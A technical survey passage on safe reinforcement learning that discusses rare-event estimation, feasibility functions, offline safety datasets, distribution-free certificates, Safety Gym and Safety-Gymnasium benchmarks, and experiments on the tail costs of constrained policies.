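*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008), by Jordan Frank, Shie Mannor and Doina Precup, is an early study of the training problem. They considered rare events that matter a great deal and occur independently of the agent's actions, such as the failure of a link in a communications network. If such events occur at their natural rate, an ordinary algorithm learns slowly and its estimates vary widely between runs.

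Their remedy requires a simulator in which the designer can change the probability of the event. The simulator produces the event far more often than it occurs naturally, and the algorithm gives each occurrence a correspondingly smaller weight. This technique, called importance sampling, leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged if the weights are right.

Suppose an event has a probability of one in 1,000 per episode and a cost of 1,000, so the expected cost per episode is 1. At the natural rate, estimating this to within a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 episodes. If the simulator produces the event in half of all episodes, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.002 and counts as a cost of 2. The expected value is still 1, but 100 episodes give the same precision.

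Frank and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge for both a table of states and an approximate value function, and tested them on random decision problems and a large network-planning task. The algorithms evaluate a given policy. To use them, someone must identify the rare event in advance and know its natural probability, because the weights depend on both.

A robot's own mistakes don't fit this setting, because how often it drives into a hazard depends on its policy.

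### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed WCSAC, argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this dependence can undo gains in safety. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations, so the algorithm has less data from which to learn which states are dangerous. Its estimates then get worse, and the policy may become less safe again. By contrast, an agent learning to collect a sparse reward gets more examples of success as it improves.

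The estimate in question is a feasibility function, which measures whether a policy can stay safe from a given state. Yang and colleagues use

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{N}\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps from state $x$ to the first violation. $F$ is 1 if the robot is already in violation and 0 if it never will be. With their discount factor of 0.97, a violation ten steps away gives about 0.74, and one 100 steps away gives about 0.05.

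Their first theorem concerns an estimate of $F$ from $K$ independent runs that all start in $x$. If $N$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and both are finite, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F(x) - F(x)}{F(x)}\right| \le \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}$$

In words, the ceiling on the relative error rises when violations take longer to arrive on average and when their timing becomes more variable.

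In the second theorem, one policy is safer than another in a given state if it is less likely to move closer to a violation at the next step. The theorem shows that the safer policy has at least as large a variance in the time to violation, and by the first theorem, a larger variance raises the upper bound on the error. The theorem assumes that one step can change the distance to a violation only by a limited amount, and that the time the robot takes to get one stage closer is only weakly correlated with the time it needs for the remaining stages. It applies to states that are far from a violation and infeasible under both policies, and in which both policies move closer to the violation at least half the time.

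A random walk shows the effect. Suppose a robot starts ten cells from a hazard and at each step moves one cell closer with probability $q$ or one cell away otherwise. The table uses $\gamma = 0.97$ and $K = 100$. (The formula for this example in Yang and colleagues' appendix multiplies the variance for one cell by the square of the number of cells. The waiting times are independent, so the correct factor is the number itself, which the table uses. The variance rises either way.)

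| Chance of moving closer | Mean steps to violation | Standard deviation | Ceiling on relative error | Actual relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 34.6 | 521% | 6.1% |

The actual error grows as the robot becomes safer, but far less than the upper bound on it does. The theorems concern only the bound, and a higher bound does not by itself imply a larger error. The bound's second term does not contain $K$, so the bound stays above zero even with unlimited data, although the estimate converges to the right answer.

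The requirement that $\mu$ be finite is a more serious restriction. If the robot has any chance of never violating the constraint from a state, the mean time to violation is infinite and the first theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore excludes a policy that fails in one episode out of 1,000 and would stay safe forever in the others.

Suppose a state leads to an immediate violation with probability $p$ and to none otherwise, so that $F = p$. The relative standard error from $K$ runs is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pK)}$. With 100 runs, this is 30% when $p$ is 0.1 and 316% when $p$ is 0.001, while the absolute error falls from 0.03 to 0.003. The relative error matters if the rare violation is a catastrophe and the estimate is multiplied by its harm. If the algorithm only compares $F$ with a threshold, the absolute error matters, and the safer policy is easier to classify.

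Yang and colleagues' algorithm treats an action as feasible when its estimated value of $F$ is at most 0.1. They use this threshold because approximation errors make the estimate positive almost everywhere. Even with a perfect estimate, the algorithm would accept an action with a 5% chance of immediate violation, or one certain to lead to a violation 80 steps later.

### A second policy that looks for violations

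The proposed remedy trains two policies at once. The primal policy, which is the one the designer wants, is trained to increase reward where the algorithm classifies an action as feasible and to reduce $F$ elsewhere. The dual policy is trained to violate the constraint, while a limit on the KL divergence keeps it close to the primal policy. When the running share of feasible samples exceeds 95%, the dual policy starts to collect half of the data, without changing the total amount.

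The dual policy visits dangerous states too often, so the algorithm corrects for this with importance sampling. The weight of a state is the product, over all the actions that led there, of the primal policy's probability for the action divided by the dual policy's. If the primal policy is half as likely as the dual to choose each of 20 actions, for example, the weight is about one in a million and the sample is practically useless. The limit on the KL divergence is meant to prevent this. The weights are approximate because an exact weight for a state would have to include every path that could lead to it.

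Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds and two million steps of training. Averaged over the tasks, it had the lowest cost of the nine methods compared and almost the highest return. The table gives results for three tasks over the last tenth of training. The first method is soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, and the other two differ only in whether they include the dual policy.

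| Task | Mean cost: Lagrangian | Without dual | With dual | Return: Lagrangian | Without dual | With dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 14.7 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 2.27 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,213 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly all tasks. The dual policy raised their share about tenfold on most tasks. Yang and colleagues measured the error in the feasibility estimate on four tasks, and the errors were more tightly concentrated around zero with the dual policy. This result is better evidence for the paradox than the theorems are, because it concerns actual errors and the total amount of data was equal.

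The dual policy can also increase cost. When it took over at a feasible share of 50% instead of 95%, average cost relative to an unconstrained agent rose from 0.003 to 0.020. Doubling the permitted KL divergence raised it to 0.060. Both changes probably made the data too different from what the primal policy would encounter.

Results still vary between random seeds. On PointPush, the cost of the dual-policy method had a standard deviation of 0.67 across seeds, larger than its mean of 0.44.

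Deliberate violations are harmless only in a simulator, and Yang and colleagues state that they designed the method for use in one. The dual policy still cannot find a hazard that the simulator does not contain.

### Learning from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded episodes. It appeals to designers who have neither a good simulator nor permission to experiment. But an offline learner cannot collect new examples of violations, so it depends on those already in the log.

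The standard collection of such data is DSRL, which Liu and colleagues built with more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks. They trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task, including CPO, FOCOPS and Lagrangian methods with PID control. During training they gradually raised or lowered the cost limit and kept the policies fairly random so that the policies would keep exploring. They then pooled the episodes and removed many that had nearly the same cost and return as others.

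This procedure deliberately produces variety. The filter thins out the thousands of similar, uneventful episodes that a normal log would contain and keeps the unusual ones. Haroon and Fleming (2026) report in *Certified Safety Curation* that 9% to 52% of episodes were within budget, depending on the dataset, so at least 48% of the episodes in every dataset went over budget.

PointGoal1, one of the DSRL datasets, has 2,022 episodes, and at least 970 of them go over budget. A careful operator's log of the same size would contain far fewer violations. If the operator went over budget once in 1,000 episodes, the log would contain about two violations on average and have a 13% chance of containing none. That failure rate is an assumption, but even a rate of one in 20 would produce only about 100 violations.

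More violations in the log give a learner that estimates the cost of actions plenty of examples, but a learner that imitates the log will copy a good deal of bad driving. Liu and colleagues found that imitating all the data usually led to high costs, while imitating only the episodes within the cost limit satisfied most constraints but earned less reward.

Imitating only the episodes within budget is also the benchmark's closest equivalent to learning from a careful operator's log, and it doesn't always work. Haroon and Fleming trained such a policy on 15 DSRL tasks, and its mean cost exceeded the budget on three of them. On one of the three, the mean cost was 44 against a budget of 25. A small error in imitation can take the robot into a state that the recorded episodes don't cover. If the operator always stayed a metre from hazards, the log doesn't show how to behave at half a metre. It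 also contains no costs, so it gives a critic no examples from which to learn to predict them.

Liu and colleagues provide filters that remove chosen parts of the data, and tested two versions. One removed high-reward episodes from the low-cost half of the data, and the other from the high-cost half. Both kept many costly episodes, so neither shows what happens when violations are almost absent. Newer work has the same gap. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) generated data with policies that ignored safety, random policies, or a mixture of both. They ended each unsafe episode at its first violation and told the learner only where it stopped, which is closer to what a human supervisor would record. Their method redistributes the cost of the violation over earlier steps, and they report about one fifth as many violations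 as before. But it needs unsafe episodes to learn from, and they acknowledge that it still depends on which situations the data cover.

### What a distribution-free certificate promises

A certificate is distribution-free if it holds for any cost distribution. The zero-failure bound is one example because it requires no assumptions about how failures occur. Haroon and Fleming apply this kind of reasoning to the training data.

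The procedure starts with a pool of recorded episodes and trains a network to score how safe each episode looks, using only comparisons between short clips. It then draws 200 episodes at random from the pool and has each one labelled as within budget or over it. The first test takes the highest-scoring 15% of the pool and checks whether the labels rule out a share of unsafe episodes above $\alpha$ in that selection. If they do, the procedure tests a larger selection, and it stops at the first failure. If the first selection fails, it certifies nothing. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the selected episodes.

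With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the first selection, and for it to be certified, roughly four or fewer of them can be unsafe. Four of the 15 tasks received a certificate.

The 10% covers all runs of the procedure, including those that end in a refusal, so the error rate among the certificates it issues can be much higher. On one task, fewer than 1% of random draws led to a certificate, but all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting with the certificate how often the procedure would certify the same pool.

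A limit of 25% is also far above the rate of a rare failure. Almost no task received a certificate at a 10% limit, and none did at 5%. To show with 90% confidence that at most one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, a tester with a large pool would need about 2,300 labelled episodes without a violation, which is more than the whole PointGoal1 dataset contains.

The certificate's main limitation is that it describes only the training set and does not guarantee anything about the policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the resulting policy had a mean cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore tested the policies separately. Pooling test episodes from all 15 tasks, they estimated a 22.4% chance of going over budget for their method and 62.7% for a policy that imitates everything. Their bound on expected cost was within budget for every seed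 on ten of the tasks.

Only a test of the policy can support a claim about future episodes, and only if those episodes resemble the ones in the test. Statistical inference from a random sample applies only to the population it was drawn from, which is the pool of recorded episodes for the certificate and whatever the simulator generates for a policy test. If the robot later works somewhere else, the old sample is no longer a random draw from the episodes it will encounter.

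Suppose a robot completes 1,000 episodes without failure on dry floors, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate there. If a share $w$ of its future episodes takes place on wet floors, where it has not been tested, the bound on its overall failure rate becomes $0.003(1-w) + w$. If one episode in 100 is on a wet floor, the bound is 1.3%, and further testing on dry floors cannot bring it below 1%. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, the tester would have to know that untested conditions make up less than one in 1,000 future episodes.

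## What the standard benchmarks contain and what papers report

Much of the published work on safe reinforcement learning uses Safety Gym or its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Robots in these simulators frequently run into hazards, but the accidents are mild and most count the same.

### Robots, tasks and hazards in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues combined three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty into 27 environments. Car is the wheeled robot described earlier. Point is simpler, with one motor for turning and one for driving, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Level 0 contains nothing dangerous, so researchers can use it to check that an algorithm learns the task. Level 1 has some dangerous objects and level 2 has many more. An environment's name combines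 the three choices, so CarGoal1 is Car on the goal task at level 1.

| Object | What it is | Where it adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | All tasks, levels 1 and 2 |
| Vase | A small, fragile block | Goal task, level 2 |
| Pillar | A solid, fixed obstacle | Push task, level 2 |
| Wrong button | Any button other than the highlighted one | Button task, levels 1 and 2 |
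| Gremlin | A fast-moving object | Button task, levels 1 and 2 |

In these benchmark environments, each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Colliding with a gremlin therefore has the same cost as clipping the edge of a circle, and touching a vase while inside a hazard has no higher cost than doing either alone. Accidents don't end the episode, which always runs for 1,000 steps.

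The designer can set where each kind of object may appear. The robot finds objects with simulated lidar, a distance sensor, and each lidar detects one kind. A robot with no lidar for pillars would have no warning of a pillar, so adding a new kind of object would test the robot's sensors as much as its policy.

The usual budget of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of the 1,000 steps. For a warehouse robot on an eight-hour shift, that would be 12 minutes in forbidden areas.

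### How the first baselines compared

Ray and colleagues call the average cost per step over training the cost rate. It is easy to compare with the budget. If the average training episode stays within the budget of 25, the cost rate is at most 0.025. They also propose ranking any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, regardless of return. Among agents that satisfy it, one ranks above another if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other.

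They trained five algorithms on the 18 environments at levels 1 and 2, with three random seeds each. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, ignore cost. TRPO is the trust-region method that CPO extends. The table gives each result as a multiple of PPO's. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the mean episode cost exceeds 25.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
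| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO's return was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but it ranks below them because it exceeded the budget in nearly all the environments. Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors. They note that their result contradicts the original CPO experiments, but they left out the learned failure predictor that gave CPO its safety margin in those experiments. They also tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that the settings may not be optimal.

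A low cost can also mean that the robot has learned very little. On the Doggo environments, the two Lagrangian methods had average returns of 0% and 5% of PPO's, about what a robot that hardly moves would score.

### What Safety-Gymnasium added

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after software the suite depended on lost support in 2021. It added a racing car with realistic steering, another four-legged robot, tasks for several agents at once, and scenes that the robot sees only through a camera. It also added new kinds of cost. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit. In another set of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball, and they incur a cost of 1 at every step in which certain finger joints leave a permitted range. For example, one joint can turn 20 degrees either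 way but is permitted only 10.

Ji and colleagues' results for PPO show how common violations are when an agent ignores cost. PPO's mean episode cost ranged from 33, for Doggo pushing a box, to 960, for a humanoid that exceeded the speed limit almost all the time. On PointGoal1 the mean was 48, so meeting the budget there requires cutting PPO's cost roughly in half.

CPO's disadvantage was less clear in this benchmark. In Ji and colleagues' results for the 20 navigation tasks at level 1, PPO with a multiplier was within budget on 14 tasks, while TRPO with a multiplier and CPO were each within budget on eight. TRPO with a multiplier is the fairer comparison for CPO because both use trust-region updates.

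The ranking can also depend on who wrote the code. Ji and colleagues compared their library, SafePO, with the code OpenAI released for Safety Gym. The table shows their figures converted to mean episode costs.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1: OpenAI's code | PointGoal1: SafePO | CarGoal1: OpenAI's code | CarGoal1: SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50 | 27 | 62 | 41 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 19 | 38 | 13 | 10 |
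| TRPO with a multiplier | 24 | 23 | 26 | 27 |

On PointGoal1, OpenAI's code makes PPO with a multiplier look much safer than CPO, and SafePO reverses the order.

Part of the difference may be chance, because these results come from only ten evaluation runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's tests on CarGoal1 indicate how much costs can vary between episodes. For policies trained only for a mean cost of 25, a third of episodes had an average cost of 54 and the rest about 5. That split implies a standard deviation of at least 22, so an average over ten such episodes has a standard error of about 7 or more. Ten episodes are therefore too few to distinguish a true mean of 23, which meets the budget, from one of 27, which does not.

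### Other simulators

Unlike the other two suites, *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives each small grid problem a hidden score for whether the agent did its task safely, in addition to the agent's reward. A tester can therefore see harm that the reward leaves out, such as the broken vase in the earlier example. Ray and colleagues note that only one of its problems concerns safe exploration.

Two newer simulators vary the conditions more. According to Ji and colleagues, safe-control-gym lets a tester disturb a robot's inputs, state and inertial properties, which could represent a gust of wind or an unexpected load. MetaDrive generates varied driving scenarios in which the danger comes from traffic and the road rather than from circular hazards on a floor.

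### Which risks researchers choose to study

A wider review suggests that researchers rarely study low-probability dangers. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) found 418 papers published between January 2017 and August 2022 and kept 72 that tested a safe method by experiment. In these they identified 178 risk factors (features of a problem that the agent should avoid or guard against). They sorted the factors by how likely each is to take effect when the agent does something that could trigger it.

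| Label | Probability | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 100% | 112 |
| Common | 50% to just under 100% | 15 |
| Sporadic | 25% to just under 50% | 3 |
| Uncommon | 10% to just under 25% | 9 |
| Rare | 1% to just under 10% | 4 |
| Very rare | Under 1% | 0 |
| Could not be classified | | 35 |

These probabilities describe what happens when an agent takes a given action, not how often it happens per episode. A hole in the floor counts as guaranteed because an agent that steps into it always falls, even if a trained agent does so only once in a million episodes. Wheels that slip once in a million moves would count as very rare. So the table shows that researchers seldom include unlikely chance events, not how often their trained agents fail. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues lacked the details to classify 35 factors, some of which could also be rare.

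According to the review, researchers study severe dangers as well as mild ones. It rates 37 of the risk factors as high or fatal in severity, mostly in areas such as self-driving cars and medicine. However, the ratings describe the real event that the simulation represents, so a simulated car crash can be rated fatal and still add only 1 to the cost.

Most of the risk factors (148) threaten the agent itself, and only ten mainly affect other people, robots or agents. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recommend that designers list the risks before building an experiment, using questions such as whether the sensors could be imprecise, whether the starting conditions could differ, and whether anyone nearby needs protection. Such a list could reveal dangers that the simulator never generates or the cost function doesn't count. The labels involve judgement, though, and the search ended before Safety-Gymnasium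 appeared.

### Whether equal costs mean equal danger

Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate partly by arguing that equal sums of costs typically mean equal amounts of risk. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a total does not distinguish a few severe events from many mild ones, and they consider a long violation more harmful than several brief ones.

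Their alternative, the expected maximum consecutive cost (EMCC), measures the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. For each batch $D$ of episodes collected during training, it takes the worst episode, and then it averages over batches:

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{\ell_\tau}\right]$$

Here $m_\tau$ is the length of the longest unsafe stretch in episode $\tau$, and $\ell_\tau$ is the episode's length. If a robot spends ten steps in a row in a hazard during a 50-step episode, the ratio $m_\tau/\ell_\tau$ is 0.2. If it instead touches the hazard's edge ten separate times for one step each, the ratio is 0.02, although the cost is 10 in both cases. Eckel and colleagues split training into thirds and report the average of the highest tenth of the batch values in each third.

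The measure was tested on Circle2D, a task in which the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. The limit is 5 unsafe steps out of 50. In the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC, the worst-case method described earlier, both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, the EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC still had episodes in which it spent about half the time in the circle.

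If anything, the comparison favors WCSAC. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode. With these batch sizes, CPO's figure reflects roughly the worst 1% of its episodes, while WCSAC's reflects roughly the worst 10%.

An algorithm can have a low EMCC and still produce an unsafe final policy. WCSAC's final policies had a mean cost of 0.01, while CPO's had one of 8.3, above the limit. TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, at 0.19, because it had learned to drive straight through the circle. Each crossing took about nine steps, so it broke the limit in every episode, but only briefly. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the mean cost.

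The measure also equates severity with duration. That makes sense for a robot in a hot or contaminated area, where harm builds up with time, but less so for a collision, where a single step at high speed can do more damage than a minute of gentle contact. Giving worse accidents a higher cost, which Safety Gym allows, would address this, but a severe accident could still have little effect on the mean if it were rare.

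Eckel and colleagues identify another problem with totals when episodes can end early. A budget of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode but in 25% of a 100-step one. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, one algorithm had a lower cost per episode than another early in training, but its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC, which corrects for length, was higher (0.85 against 0.76).

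### What papers report

The table sets five papers from 2026 beside three older ones. They illustrate the range of practice and are not a systematic sample.

| Paper | Environment | Seeds | Episodes behind the result | Safety statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues (2019) | 18 Safety Gym tasks | 3 | End of training | Excess of mean cost over budget, cost rate |
| Ji and colleagues (2023) | 54 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | Several | 10 test runs | Mean cost |
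| Eckel and colleagues (2024) | Circle2D and three Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 3 | 100 test episodes on Circle2D, 10 on the others | Mean cost, mean of the worst half, cost rate, EMCC |
| Yang and colleagues (2026) | 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 5 | Last tenth of training | Mean cost |
| Chemingui and colleagues (2026) | Goal and circle tasks | 6 | Last fifth of training | Share of episodes within budget |
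| Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) | CarGoal1 | 5 | 1,000 test episodes per seed | Mean cost, share of episodes over budget, mean cost of those |
| Gelo and colleagues (2026) | Simulated motorway and robot arm | 3 to 5 | 1,000 test episodes per policy | Share of episodes with a violation |
| Yun and colleagues (2026) | Lane-keeping vehicle and quadrotor | 10 | 1,000 test episodes per seed | Share of episodes without a violation, largest violation |

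The number of test episodes varies a hundredfold between papers, from 10 to 1,000. At 95% confidence, 10 episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%, while 1,000 rule out rates above 0.3%. Results from the end of training can also cover many episodes. The last fifth of Chemingui and colleagues' training runs, for example, covers about 2,000 episodes per seed. But the policy was still changing during those episodes, so they do not give the failure rate of any single policy.

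Reporting only a mean cost is less common among the newer papers in the table. Four of the five from 2026 report how often episodes go wrong, and two of those also report how badly. Five papers are too few to establish a trend.

Reported results also depend on how researchers choose which policy to test. Gelo and colleagues trained three policies for each setting and evaluated the one with the lowest violation rate. This is a sensible way to choose a policy for use, but it makes an algorithm look more reliable than it would if it were trained only once. If half of all training runs produced a flawed policy, at least one of three would still be sound 87.5% of the time.

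### Do benchmarks contain too few risky events?

It depends on the kind of event. The table compares ordinary violations, for a policy that exactly meets the usual budget, with an accident that happens in one episode out of 1,000. The batch and training run sizes are those Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car.

| Amount of data | Expected number of unsafe steps | Chance of at least one 1-in-1,000 accident |
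|---|---|---|
| Test of 10 episodes | 250 | 1% |
| Training batch of 30 episodes | 750 | 3% |
| Test of 1,000 episodes | 25,000 | 63% |
| Training run of 10,000 episodes | 250,000 | Over 99.99% |

Ordinary violations are common in both training and testing, so the claim that benchmarks contain too few risky events is wrong for violations of this kind. PPO's measured cost exceeded the budget throughout Safety-Gymnasium. Even with Moghimi and Ávila Pires's policies that had learned to keep the mean cost within budget, about a third of episodes exceeded it.

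Very safe policies are the exception. Yang and colleagues' method had a mean cost of 0.09 on the Point robot's goal task, or about one unsafe step every 11 episodes. Ten test episodes would contain about one unsafe step on average, and often none, so testing a very safe policy can require more episodes than testing a mediocre one.

The standard Safety Gym environments contain no severe accidents. By design, the cost of a step never exceeds 1, so an episode can have a very high total cost only if the robot spends a long time in danger.

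The simulator draws layouts from a continuous distribution, so some rare ones probably trap a robot between hazards. The design does not directly show how often this happens, and the published mean costs show neither the frequency nor how the trained robots cope. An ordinary benchmark score also does not measure performance in unfamiliar situations, because the test layouts come from the training distribution.

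Neither the review of 72 papers nor the EMCC experiments test whether robots trained on these benchmarks would fail in use because the benchmarks lack such events. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results on their own benchmark may not transfer to complex, safety-critical applications, and that the benchmark does not cover every kind of constraint, particularly those that concern people working with machines.

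### The case for simple benchmarks

A simple benchmark takes little computing power to run. Training on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments with several seeds takes a lot, so Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six that includes every robot and task. Circle2D episodes last only 50 steps. With a simple benchmark, a researcher can use the same computing power to run more seeds and longer tests, which matter more for finding rare failures than realistic scenery does.

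Shared tasks also make mistakes visible. On CarButton1, Ji and colleagues measured a mean cost of about 30 with their version of FOCOPS and about 150 with the original code. Without a common task, a reader comparing two papers couldn't tell that the same algorithm could give such different results. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues encourage researchers to use standard benchmarks because they make studies easier to compare, but they also want more tests on complex problems.

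These benchmarks are also easy to extend. Ray and colleagues suggest training an agent at one level and transferring it to the other, and they built their tool so that users could separate training layouts from test layouts. Ji and colleagues say that a custom environment takes about 100 lines of code. Such an environment could include a gremlin in one layout out of 1,000 and assign a cost of 1,000 to colliding with it. Running the thousands of episodes needed to test the result would be harder.

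## Experiments that measure the worst episodes of trained policies

A mean cost alone does not show how high the cost gets in the worst episodes. In an October 2026 preprint, Tetteh and Fleming measured those episodes for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. All five algorithms are designed to keep the mean cost within a budget, which was 25 in these experiments.

### Five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks

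Tetteh and Fleming trained each policy for a million steps, then tested it on 100 episodes, each with a new layout. "Tail cost" in the table is the average cost of the ten most costly episodes, which is the CVaR at level 0.1. The last column is calculated from the mean and the tail cost. SAC, PPO and TRPO each use a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Mean of the other 90 episodes |
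|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
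| PointButton1 | TRPO | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, so none of these results is tail-safe. But eight of the nine also exceed the budget on mean cost, so an ordinary test would have rejected them. For the three policies with the highest returns on PointGoal1, even the 90 lowest-cost episodes had a mean cost of 40 or more, so those robots routinely drove through hazards.

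CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. Its mean cost of 19 is within the budget of 25, but its worst ten episodes average 139 and account for nearly three quarters of the total cost. These figures are averages over three training runs, so the mean cost of a single run may still have exceeded the budget.

The means are high compared with some earlier results. Ji and colleagues measured 23 for TRPO with a multiplier on PointGoal1, less than half the 47 here. Differences between implementations may explain part of this. The test procedure could also matter, because Tetteh and Fleming removed the randomness from each policy and always used its average action. A policy that meets its safety limit by choosing at random between an unsafe route and a safe one can't do so under this procedure.

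### More cases of a safe mean and an unsafe tail

Tetteh and Fleming found two more cases on PointPush1, the box-pushing task. SAC with a multiplier had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. OQ-SAC, their adaptation of McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic method, had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. In both cases, nearly all the cost came from the worst ten episodes. Both had returns of about zero, and CPO's return on PointGoal1 was only 2.9, so all three robots achieved little or nothing.

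Milder cases occur on the velocity tasks, where simulated legged robots run under a speed limit. PPO with a multiplier had an average tail cost of 18 on the Hopper robot and 15 on the Ant robot, both within the budget of 25, but on each task at least one of the three policies had a tail cost above 25. The average mean costs were 7.5 and 4.1, too low for any of the three policies to have had a mean above 25. The policies with unsafe tails therefore met the budget on mean cost, and averaging over training runs also hid their high tail costs.

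The 18 such policies in *BCPPO* came from a weaker test, which used only 20 episodes per policy and defined the tail as the worst 5%, or a single episode. Its cost was also artificial, combining a small penalty for large motor commands with an occasional spike when the sensor readings were jointly above a threshold.

A policy that is safe on average sometimes has unsafe worst episodes, but in the navigation experiments most policies with unsafe worst episodes were also unsafe on average.

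### Stricter constraints on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs with one seed each.

- In 13 runs, a learned critic predicted whether the robot could stay safe, as in RESPO.
- In four runs, the policy kept track of its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
- In 12 runs, the multiplier responded to the tail of the ten most recent training episodes, measured either by CVaR or by the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
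- In nine runs, a critic learned quantiles of future cost, and the policy paid a penalty for the worst of them.

Twenty-nine of these runs were on PointGoal1 and nine were on PointButton1. As the penalties grew stronger, returns fell towards zero, but the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two methods tested had tail costs between 200 and 420, again with almost no return. Ordinary TRPO with a multiplier did better on PointGoal1, with a tail cost of 110 and a return of 25.7.

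A robot that gives up on its task can still have episodes with very high cost, plausibly because a robot with little incentive to move can drift into a hazard and stay there, at a cost of 1 per step. Tetteh and Fleming plotted 40 episodes for one OQ-SAC policy per task, and in the navigation episodes with the highest cost, the violations continued over much of the episode. Another difficulty, they suggest, is that the hazards are in places the robot has to pass through, so a penalty that discourages danger also discourages the task. Their experiment does not isolate either cause.

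### Why running robots did better

The results for running robots were much better. The table compares OQ-SAC to SAC with a multiplier on all eight tasks, again with 100 test episodes per policy and usually three seeds.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | Mean cost | Tail cost | SAC: return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
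| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 45 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 49 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and with four of five seeds on Walker2d. The fifth had a tail cost of 28.3.

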